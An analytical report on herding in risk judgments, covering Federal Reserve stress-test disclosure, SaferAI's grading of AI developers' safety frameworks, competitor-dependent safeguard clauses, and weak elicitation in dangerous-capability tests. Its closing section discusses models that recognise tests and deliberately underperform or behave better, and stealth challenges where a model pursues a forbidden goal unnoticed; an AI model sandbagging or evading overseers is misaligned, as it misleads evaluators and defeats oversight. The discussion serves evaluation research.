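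The result has directly affected capital requirements since 2020. The Federal Reserve uses it to set the buffer a bank must hold on top of the minimum. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio from its starting point to its lowest point in the scenario, plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and its dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%.

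The Federal Reserve projects the losses by applying its own models to data from the banks. One reason it gave for this independence in its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) was that banks' own models often give materially different losses for the same portfolios, and it cited Firestone and Rezende's work on syndicated loans among other studies. Using one set of models for every bank makes the results comparable and removes the banks' incentives from the projections, but an error in those models affects every bank's requirement.

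For years the Federal Reserve published only part of how the models worked. The Federal Reserve (2019) acknowledged that openness could make the tests more credible and bring in useful criticism from academics, but warned that if it published everything, banks could change their business in ways that improved their results without reducing their risks. It also warned that if banks all bought the assets that the models treated leniently, they would lose money together when those assets fell.

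The Federal Reserve called the other danger a "model monoculture". Large banks also run their own stress tests, and if they had the Federal Reserve's full models, they might copy them and stop building their own capacity to measure risk. All banks would then have similar internal models and could miss risks peculiar to their own business. The Federal Reserve cited a 2013 article by Til Schuermann, an early architect of the tests, for this argument. As a compromise, it decided to publish some important equations, the main variables, and estimated loss rates for groups of loans and for hypothetical portfolios.

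The agency that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large American mortgage companies, had already disclosed its stress-test model in full. According to a historical study cited by one commenter on the 2019 plan, this disclosure made the test ineffective. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, makes a similar point in a published speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). He argues that the companies' tests had become formulaic before the financial crisis and failed to capture growing risks.

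### The decision to publish them

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests. In a statement reproduced in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they argued that the way it ran the tests violated due process and the US law on how agencies make rules. The Federal Reserve announced the same month that it would open its stress test models to public comment.

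The resulting proposal, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), came with the models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations. The Federal Reserve would publish this documentation every year, invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models, and respond to substantive comments before making such a change.

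The Fed expected that publishing its stress test models would give banks and the public more confidence that the tests were fair, let outside experts help improve the models, help banks plan their capital better, and help investors judge banks' risks more accurately. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, in American Banker, reports that Stephen Miran, a Fed governor, argued that the test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that disclosure would bring. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, objected to the existing system's limited transparency, the unreasonable swings in its results and the lack of a meaningful appeals process, the article adds.

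The argument for outside scrutiny of the Federal Reserve's models is strong, because the secrecy that protects their integrity also hides their errors. If the models understate a risk, comparing banks will not reveal it, but an outside economist who can read the equations might find it.

Barr voted against the proposal. In Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he doubts that comments would be so balanced. Banks have a reason to object to whatever raises their requirements and to keep quiet about whatever lowers them. If the Federal Reserve responds to such comments year after year, its models will gradually become more lenient, which Barr calls a one-way ratchet. How lenient they become depends on who comments and how the Federal Reserve weighs the comments. The 2019 plan drew only twelve letters, but they came from academics and public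 interest groups as well as banks and their associations.

Barr repeated the warning about a monoculture and added that banks might crowd into the same favoured assets. He also objected to the model changes that came with the proposal. In the 2024 or 2025 test, the new credit, market and operational risk models would have produced capital ratios about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its model of banks' revenue to offset most of this, and estimated that overall requirements would not change materially. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model would rely on banks' own industry estimates of some income and costs, which would give them a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

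In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Barr dissented, and in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) he describes the freeze as an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks.

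The Federal Reserve finalised the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the proposals (*BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, on the Brazilian news site TNOnline). The public will comment each year on the scenarios and on material model changes. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average a bank's two most recent results. It expects this and the other changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Barr dissented, saying the rules would significantly weaken the test.

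The Federal Reserve will test banks with large trading books against two market shocks each year and count the larger loss, which may make the test harder to game. A bank that has arranged its positions to do well in one shock could still do badly in the other, although it will be able to comment on both in advance.

### A supervisor's model in place of the median

If the American critics are right, banks will converge on their supervisor's model, not on a peer median. In the rule above, the supervisor's estimate r then replaces m:

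xᵢ = (1 − λ)sᵢ + λr

This matters because r does not depend on what the banks report, so an independent standard can correct a shared bias or create one. Suppose the true risk is 8%, the supervisor's model gives 6%, and λ is again 0.5. The six firms' mean report rises from 2.95% to about 4.5%, which a pull towards their own median could not achieve. But if the supervisor's model gives 2%, the mean falls to about 2.5%, further from the true risk.

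The same loss of separate opinions occurs here. The range of the six reports halves whether r is 2% or 6%, and a bank that copies the supervisor's model adds no evidence by agreeing with it. The Federal Reserve could then no longer discover its own mistakes by noticing that several banks with good data keep getting a different answer.

r can also be more or less independent. If banks' comments push the models towards leniency, or if the models use the industry's own estimates, r moves towards what the banks already believe. The supervisor's model then becomes more like a peer median, but has more authority than one.

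Schuermann and Barr have proposed different remedies. Schuermann has argued that the Federal Reserve relies too much on its own models and should also use banks' internal projections, according to *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models*. This would bring more opinions into the test, but banks have an interest in projecting low losses. Barr would keep the models private and set the buffers by regulation instead of from the test results, at a level that kept total capital from falling. Banks would have less to gain from copying or gaming the test, though he concedes that fixed buffers would reflect each bank's risks less closely.

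### How strong the evidence is

There is little evidence that banks change their models because of a benchmark. In the clearest American example, banks changed their positions instead. According to Barr's speech, some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and at some banks they reduced projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little lasting protection, because renewing them in a real downturn would have been prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

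This shows that banks respond to a supervisor's test when capital depends on it, and that they could do so without seeing the full models, but not that they replaced their own models with copies. Barr also opposes disclosure and chose the example to support his case, and he gives no figures for individual banks.

*DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the American stress tests, discusses an analysis of results from 2015 to 2017. The analysts worried that highly predictable results could lead banks to optimise for the test and neglect risks that are harder to detect. Nobody can repeat the analysis with current data. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has published results for only one adverse scenario, most banks now take part only every other year, and fewer have to produce figures with their own models. There is therefore less information that could reveal a monoculture, and the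 Federal Reserve has now published the models that banks might copy.

The narrowing of European PDs is compatible with herding, but common rules explain it better. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that gaming would increase but, according to Barr, did not try to estimate how much it would lower capital. The theory of reputational herding is clear, and bankers have obvious reasons to herd, but how much herding affects risk judgments is unknown.

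### When common rules make banks act alike

Banks that measure risk in the same way may also trade in the same way, which can increase the risk. Avinash Persaud made this argument in *Sending the Herd Off the Cliff Edge* (2000), an essay on banks that limit their positions by value at risk (VaR). When markets become more volatile, VaR rises and several banks reach their limits at about the same time. They sell similar assets, each acting prudently on its own figures, but the combined sales push prices down further and raise volatility again, so more banks reach their limits.

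Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued more broadly in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002) that a risk model breaks down once regulators use it to constrain banks. A statistical risk model treats market prices as independent of what its users do. That is roughly true in calm periods, when banks trade for many different reasons, but not in a crisis, when they all try to reduce the same risks. Data from calm periods are therefore a poor guide to a crisis.

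Suppose that ten banks each estimate that they would lose $50 million by selling a position, and that this is correct for a bank selling alone. If all ten sell at once, each might lose $100 million. All ten estimates would then be too low by the same factor, and none would be an outlier. The common practice causes this shared bias by raising the true risk while the estimates stay the same.

O'Brien and Szerszeń's data from the financial crisis support only part of this account. The American banks' VaRs rose together, as Persaud's argument requires, but their daily trading results were only weakly correlated.

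*Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a GlobalCapital opinion piece on the Basel Committee's 2016 proposals, notes that the Committee said it valued different views of risk among banks, which should help prevent herd behaviour. The same proposals would have set minimums for the inputs and outputs of banks' models, and the piece calls these aims contradictory. They do conflict, but a minimum has an advantage over a median because it raises only estimates that are too low by an outside standard and leaves the high ones alone. The piece also accepts the common view that the earlier freedom had let banks understate their risks, so some of the diversity it defends was variation in how much they understated them.

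### Herding or learning

Firms may also converge because they have learned from one another. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews both kinds of theory, distinguishing social learning, in which people treat others' choices as evidence, from imitation that protects a reputation.

A large λ does not prove herding, because learning from peers can justify a very strong pull. If six firms have equally good and independent information and no shared bias, each should give its own view only a sixth of the weight and the other five views the rest. A bank with few defaults in its records should not ignore banks with many. Supervisors who make the worst banks repair their models also narrow the spread, and they improve the estimates.

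When later firms reasonably trust earlier firms' judgments more than their own evidence, their reports stop adding information, and an early mistake can spread through a whole industry. Economists call this an informational cascade. A supervisor who counts the matching reports as separate opinions will be overconfident, even if the firms were sincerely trying to learn from each other.

Some observations would help to tell learning from reputational herding:

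| What to observe | If firms are learning | If firms are herding |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against later defaults | They fall as the spread narrows | The spread narrows, but errors need not fall |
| Which firms move most | Those with little data of their own | Those furthest from the median, however good their data |
| A benchmark with no follow-up by supervisors | Firms still move towards it | Firms have little reason to move |
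| Estimates that do not affect capital | They move as much as those that do | They move less |

The last comparison resembles one by Behn and colleagues, who found that banks in Germany had lower PDs for loans whose capital requirements depended on them. None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, a bank far from the median may have moved because its model really was the worst.

Supervisors could make the question easier to answer by asking each firm for its estimate, and the evidence behind it, before showing it the median. They could then calculate λ directly from the first estimate and any revised one, and ask what new evidence justified the change. A record of first estimates would also preserve the sixth firm's 7.5% after the firm moved closer to the others.

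## AI developers' safety frameworks measured against each other and against an outside standard

AI developers rarely publish a risk estimate as precise as a PD, but many publish a safety framework. Researchers have graded twelve of these frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries. The best earned about a third of the available marks, but it looks strong beside the median of 18%. Several developers have also made their safeguards depend partly on their competitors' conduct, so they can cite a rival's weak safeguards to justify weakening their own.

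### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) assesses the frameworks of the twelve that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had made the promise but not published a framework. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

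The assessment scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (reducing risks with safeguards), and governance. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the matter, 25% for partial coverage with few details, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

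On external audits, for example, the technology company G42 scored 90% because it promised a yearly outside audit of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly yearly outside review that covers only whether it followed its procedures, and NVIDIA scored 0%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopts the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion. For example, OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions, but 0% for oversight by a body outside the board. Anthropic scored 25% and 75% on the same criteria. None of the three averaged more than 50% across the two, but a company that matched the best score on each would average about 83%.

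| Part of the framework | Median | Best single firm | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Setting a risk tolerance (within risk analysis) | 7% | 22% | 23% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, OpenAI was one point behind, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. The median for risk tolerance comes from the firms' individual scores.

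### What each yardstick shows

A reviewer who had only the twelve overall scores, and flagged any firm at less than half or more than double the median, would flag only Cohere. Anthropic would look excellent, with nearly twice the median score. Yet measured against the outside criteria, no company earned half the marks in any of the four parts.

The peer ceiling is useful for a different purpose, because it shows what companies have already promised. If a developer says it can't commit to testing its models on a fixed schedule, a regulator can point to Naver, which committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Stelling and colleagues consider this one of the main benefits of comparative assessment. A developer could object that a standard borrowed from nuclear power doesn't fit because AI is different, but that objection doesn't apply to a competitor's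 published commitment.

Developers do learn from one another in this way. In two footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Copying a rival's commitment may also be reputational herding, but the motive matters less if the commitment is good.

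However, a commitment to do something is weaker evidence that it is feasible than a company actually doing it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered leaders in model capabilities. Smaller developers may have found good practices that the leaders neglected. But Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may also find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

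Peer benchmarking also cannot set a standard higher than the best that any peer has done. If all twelve companies adopted every best practice found among them, each would score 54%. A peer comparison would then find no differences, although every framework would still lack almost half the marks. The problem is greatest for risk tolerance, where adopting every best practice would take a company to only 23%, one point above Meta's score.

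A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies had set a tolerance in this form. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not state the highest probability of such harm it would accept. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of misuse. Without stated probabilities, the two companies' judgments of "low" risk are hard to compare.

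On three criteria, all twelve companies scored 0%. None had expressed its risk tolerance fully in numbers, none had justified departing from the tolerances used in other industries, and none had promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Because every company is at the median on these criteria, a reviewer who looked only for outliers would find nothing to question, even though the whole industry had left out three things the outside standard requires.

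Fixed criteria also let a reviewer see whether standards are slipping. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study and lost marks on several criteria. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by whether AI could double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. It replaced that test with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which is harder to check. If all twelve companies had loosened their wording equally, their ranking would not have changed.

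xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which were missing from the final version in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests. The timing looks bad, but it does not establish why xAI removed them. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company may simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, and that without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which has happened.

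### What a low score does not prove

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, not the accuracy of risk judgments, so a median of 18% does not mean that AI developers underestimate their models' risks. A company could describe its process in great detail and still greatly underestimate a risk, for instance because of errors in its capability tests. It could also define a danger threshold precisely but set it too high, and the study's method would not detect this.

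Written commitments are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Other developers may take precautions they do not publish. Stelling and colleagues argue that a low score still matters because their criteria cover things a company ought to disclose. That is a good argument about accountability, but the score does not measure how safe the company is.

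The criteria are open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. The risks also differ, because an airline regulator can learn from accidents and near misses, whereas some harms AI frameworks cover have never happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, which makes any detailed scoring scheme provisional. But it also finds that emerging AI practices are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it. This supports SaferAI's general concern, although the two papers share an author and so are not fully independent.

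SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish the reasoning behind each score so that readers can check it. They chose the weights themselves, so the difference between, say, 16% and 20% should not be taken to mean much. The three criteria on which every framework scored zero are stronger evidence, because no choice of weights could change those scores.

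The scores have aged as well. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten it.

### A second grading with a different ranking

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with severe risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on a wider range of evidence, including their safety research and reports on individual models as well as their frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the index covers 33 indicators in six areas. A panel of outside experts assigns letter grades based on this evidence, and in the winter 2025 edition no company scored above a C+ overall.

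The Index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta ahead by 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, another independent scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to their decision to score only the frameworks. Meta's framework contains detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe might happen, which count for a great deal under that method. Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary language, and the company's research does not count.

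The disagreement is a reason not to treat any one grading as correct, because each grader's choices affect what counts as a shortfall. The gradings differ less on how well the companies do overall than on their ranking, since even the leaders fall well short on both SaferAI's scale and the Index's.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several AI developers allow their safeguards or danger thresholds to depend on what competitors do. This makes peer comparison part of their risk judgment, whereas companies usually compare themselves with peers after making a judgment.

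OpenAI published the most explicit conditions in April 2025. Its clause applies if another developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area of risk, but only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
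- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI reasons that a dangerous system elsewhere raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. It included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics nevertheless focused on the clause when the framework came out.

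OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk other companies' models already pose. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to this step, so as worded it would let OpenAI factor in a rival's weak safeguards without a public announcement.

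OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published that May on its legal obligations in California and the EU, OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks, so the wording of the rewritten clause will matter.

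Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar trigger. If another developer had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". Stelling and colleagues note that, in return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

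In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, effective in July.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic will maintain at least a set level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The protections include filters that detect dangerous use, access controls and security measures. For a model that could carry out high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic unconditionally promises only to describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors them.

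In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change, for which he takes significant responsibility. He points out that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that the company had given the impression it would pause unilaterally. He also felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their revisions.

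Google DeepMind added its provision in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that it lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk the model adds relative to competitors' models. The provision is therefore easier to invoke than OpenAI's, which requires proof that a particular rival has acted. Version 3.0 also promises more generally to assess risk "holistically" and to balance safety with innovation, but Stelling and colleagues found no stated method for doing so.

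Meta's framework differs in that competitors' releases affect whether a model counts as dangerous. The relevant threshold applies only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same scenario, Meta's model may fall below the threshold even though its capabilities have not changed.

The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers compare models, but to spare them from repeating a full assessment for each minor variant. A developer may assess a new model less extensively, for example without independent outside evaluators, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well, so it will often be one of the developer's own. The developer will normally have already assessed that model's risks and found them acceptable. The new model must not be materially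 more capable in dangerous ways or create new routes to harm.

A competitor's reckless release does not lower the standard under this provision, because a model with unacceptable risks should not qualify as a reference. But if a developer was too optimistic about the reference model's risks, the same error will carry over to any later model that is no riskier, because that model does not get a full new assessment.

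### Collective weakening and the case for flexibility

Stelling and colleagues warn that safety standards tied to competitors can weaken collectively. When one developer lowers its safeguards, it also lowers the baseline the others measure themselves against. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2%, and ten developers relax their safeguards one after another, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that it raised the existing risk by no more than a tenth, even though together they doubled it to 4%.

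OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but does not stop it, because the promise sets no minimum level of protection. If the rival blocks 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle drop to 51%. If the rival later falls to 30%, OpenAI could drop to 31%.

Supporters of such clauses reply that one company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors proceed anyway. Stelling and colleagues cite an industry body's argument that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. The reply has some force for misuse, because a criminal can pick the least protected model. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack and can choose between two equally capable models. A careful developer blocks 99% of attempts on its model, while its rival blocks half. If all the criminals use the rival's model, 500 attempts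 succeed, and the total would be the same if the careful developer blocked only 60%.

The result changes if some criminals do not switch. If 400 of the attempts still go to the careful developer, a total of 304 succeed when it blocks 99% of those it receives, and 460 succeed when it blocks only 60%. Lowering its block rate would therefore raise the number of successes by about half, even though the developer would still be more protective than its rival. Whether its restraint is worthwhile depends on how easily people can switch and how similar the models are, which are both empirical questions.

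The argument is weaker for harm that a model might cause without a malicious user. If one developer loses control of a system, a second developer's precautions still prevent a second accident. A rival's carelessness adds to the total risk, and it does not make another unsafe system harmless.

OpenAI's first condition, that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, is meant to separate these cases. But OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets the condition, so this safeguard against optimism depends on another of the company's own risk judgments. An outside body could apply the same condition with more authority, especially if it added up the effects of every developer's changes.

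The evidence for a downward spiral is still limited. Stelling and colleagues document revisions that weakened several commitments at xAI and Google DeepMind, but they do not attribute the revisions to a competitor's conduct. Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause is closer to what they feared, since its policy had long allowed for changes if rivals did not follow. However, Anthropic kept some protections unconditional.

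Developers can avoid part of the problem by using a baseline from a fixed date. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI defines "High" capability by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Dangerous models that competitors release later do not change that baseline, so they cannot make the next model look safer on this measure.

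## AI developers' tests for dangerous capabilities

A safety framework does not protect against a dangerous ability that the developer's tests miss. Some published tests have understated models' abilities severalfold. In biology, however, developers have also declared, as a precaution, that models had reached danger thresholds, and a later trial found no clear benefit to novices from the models of that time. Developers have reasons to make the same errors, but not all the evidence suggests that they are too optimistic.

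### Why a weak test makes a model look safer

Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out a model's best performance. If the tester gives a model no tools, unclear instructions or only one attempt, it may fail a task it could otherwise have completed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, adds that models sometimes give up too early or format an answer incorrectly. Users can fix such problems, and someone planning an attack would have a strong motive to do so.

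Weak elicitation mostly makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. A model can easily fail a difficult task for a trivial reason but is unlikely to complete one by accident.

The number of attempts allowed can by itself greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model completes a task in 15% of independent attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will record a success rate of 15%, but one who allows ten and counts the task as solved if any succeeds will record about 80%. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see at once whether a break-in worked and try again, while someone growing a virus may wait weeks to learn that some advice was wrong.

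### From 5% to 100% on Meta's cyber tests

Stein-Perlman's critique of company reports from 2025 and earlier cites a set of Meta's cyber tests on which performance rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers improved the elicitation. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of Google's security research team Project Zero, reported these figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, not a Meta model.

Meta had published the tests in *CyberSecEval 2* (2024). Each one is a small program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an input overwrite neighbouring memory. The model has to write an input that exploits the flaw. Meta gave the model the program's code and told it to give only the answer, with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let models reason at length, run scripts, inspect the program with a debugger and correct their mistakes over up to 16 steps.

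| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

Meta's paper reports a score of 5% for GPT-4 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand got 2% when they repeated the test. With tools, the model reached 100% after ten attempts. Extra attempts without tools raised its score only to 20%, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason.

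Two of the four models could solve nearly all the tests, but with Meta's prompt all four scored between 0% and 2%. A reviewer comparing those scores would have seen close agreement, because the weak test hid the differences between the models as well as their abilities.

The better set-up was also incomplete, because its prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

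Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. In a second group of Meta's tests, on more complex memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's best score with tools was 76%. The score fell to 55% after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended and much easier way to crash some of the programs.

Meta had concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand also thought that the models had to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been right, but a score of 5% was no evidence for it. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta used buffer overflow and memory tests again, on its own Llama 3 405B. It found that the model did better than the comparison models but lacked "breakthrough exploitation capabilities". Glazunov and Brand did not test that model, so their results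 do not show whether Meta underestimated it.

### From 0.15 to 0.73 on Google DeepMind's AI research test

Stein-Perlman's second large correction concerns RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 means the model matched a good human-written solution. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro from single attempts, then about 0.72 after counting several attempts. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google gives the corrected score as 0.73 and says it recalculated the result using the method of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

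The score rose almost fivefold, but Google still concluded that the model had not reached the danger threshold for AI research, and some of its reasoning did not change. In the updated card, Google still states that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and relies partly on its "poor median performance" to rule out a substantial speed-up of AI research. The higher score can be consistent with these statements if a typical attempt is poor and the best of several is good. But a company that used the model for research could run it many times and keep the best result, so the median is weak evidence against a substantial speed-up.

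Google also had a better argument, that RE-Bench covers only some of the skills needed to automate AI research. A model could score 1 and still be unable to run a research programme.

Anthropic's tests had a similar gap. When Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, its Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21, while the same model had scored 0.51 in METR's tests. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman says there may be a good reason for the difference but criticizes Anthropic for not giving it.

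### What changed by 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes stronger methods. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual safeguards, to measure its underlying ability to evade safeguards and run influence operations. This kept Anthropic from mistaking a refusal for an inability, which can happen when a developer tests only the finished product.

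Anthropic also ran a trial in which people planned laboratory work in virology. One group had the helpful-only Mythos Preview, another had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and a third had no AI help. Unlike a test score, such a trial measures how much the model adds to what people can already do.

These improve on a single attempt at a benchmark, but they come from one developer's account of one model. They do not show whether other developers have closed their elicitation gaps or how much Anthropic has narrowed its own.

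### Shared benchmarks and testers

Developers often use the same tests. Google and Anthropic have both used RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology. Google has also used published question sets on virology and weapons of mass destruction. Some developers also hire the same outside testers. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes the firm's work with major developers to evaluate their models' capabilities.

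Developers also share testing habits. Stein-Perlman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, as Google DeepMind originally did. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a developer can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds far more often. If all three companies count only single attempts, their scores will be too low for threats where an attacker can try repeatedly.

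Sharing a benchmark makes developers' errors more alike, but it can lead them to overstate a danger as well as understate it. LAB-Bench tests knowledge and short tasks on a screen, but producing a virus requires practical skill over many weeks. If every developer treats a high score as a sign that a model could help a novice in the laboratory, they may all overstate that risk.

### Models that recognise a test

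A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test or deliberately underperform. Delaney and colleagues treat both as forms of AI misbehaviour that developers should look for. If several developers' models did this, their test results would all be too reassuring.

Google measured some of the abilities involved. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of 11 challenges on situational awareness, which test whether a model can work out and use details of its own surroundings. It also solved two of five on stealth, which test whether it can pursue a forbidden goal without an overseer noticing. The model dates from early 2025, and later ones are more capable. The challenges measure what a model can do when the task calls for it, not how often it recognises an ordinary test and changes its behaviour. The results make this cause of shared optimism plausible, but they don't show that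 it has lowered any developer's results.

### Similar commercial incentives

Developers leave themselves a lot of room to interpret their test results, which is the clearest sign that their shared interest in judging risks to be low might matter. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that they seldom explain why a result means a model is safe, or what result would change their minds.

OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model scored so well on one that the test was close to its useful limit, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what would count as reaching that point. When writing about Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that LAB-Bench could no longer rule out danger because models scored too highly on it. In its Claude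 4 report, Anthropic said only that its models were below the threshold on that test.

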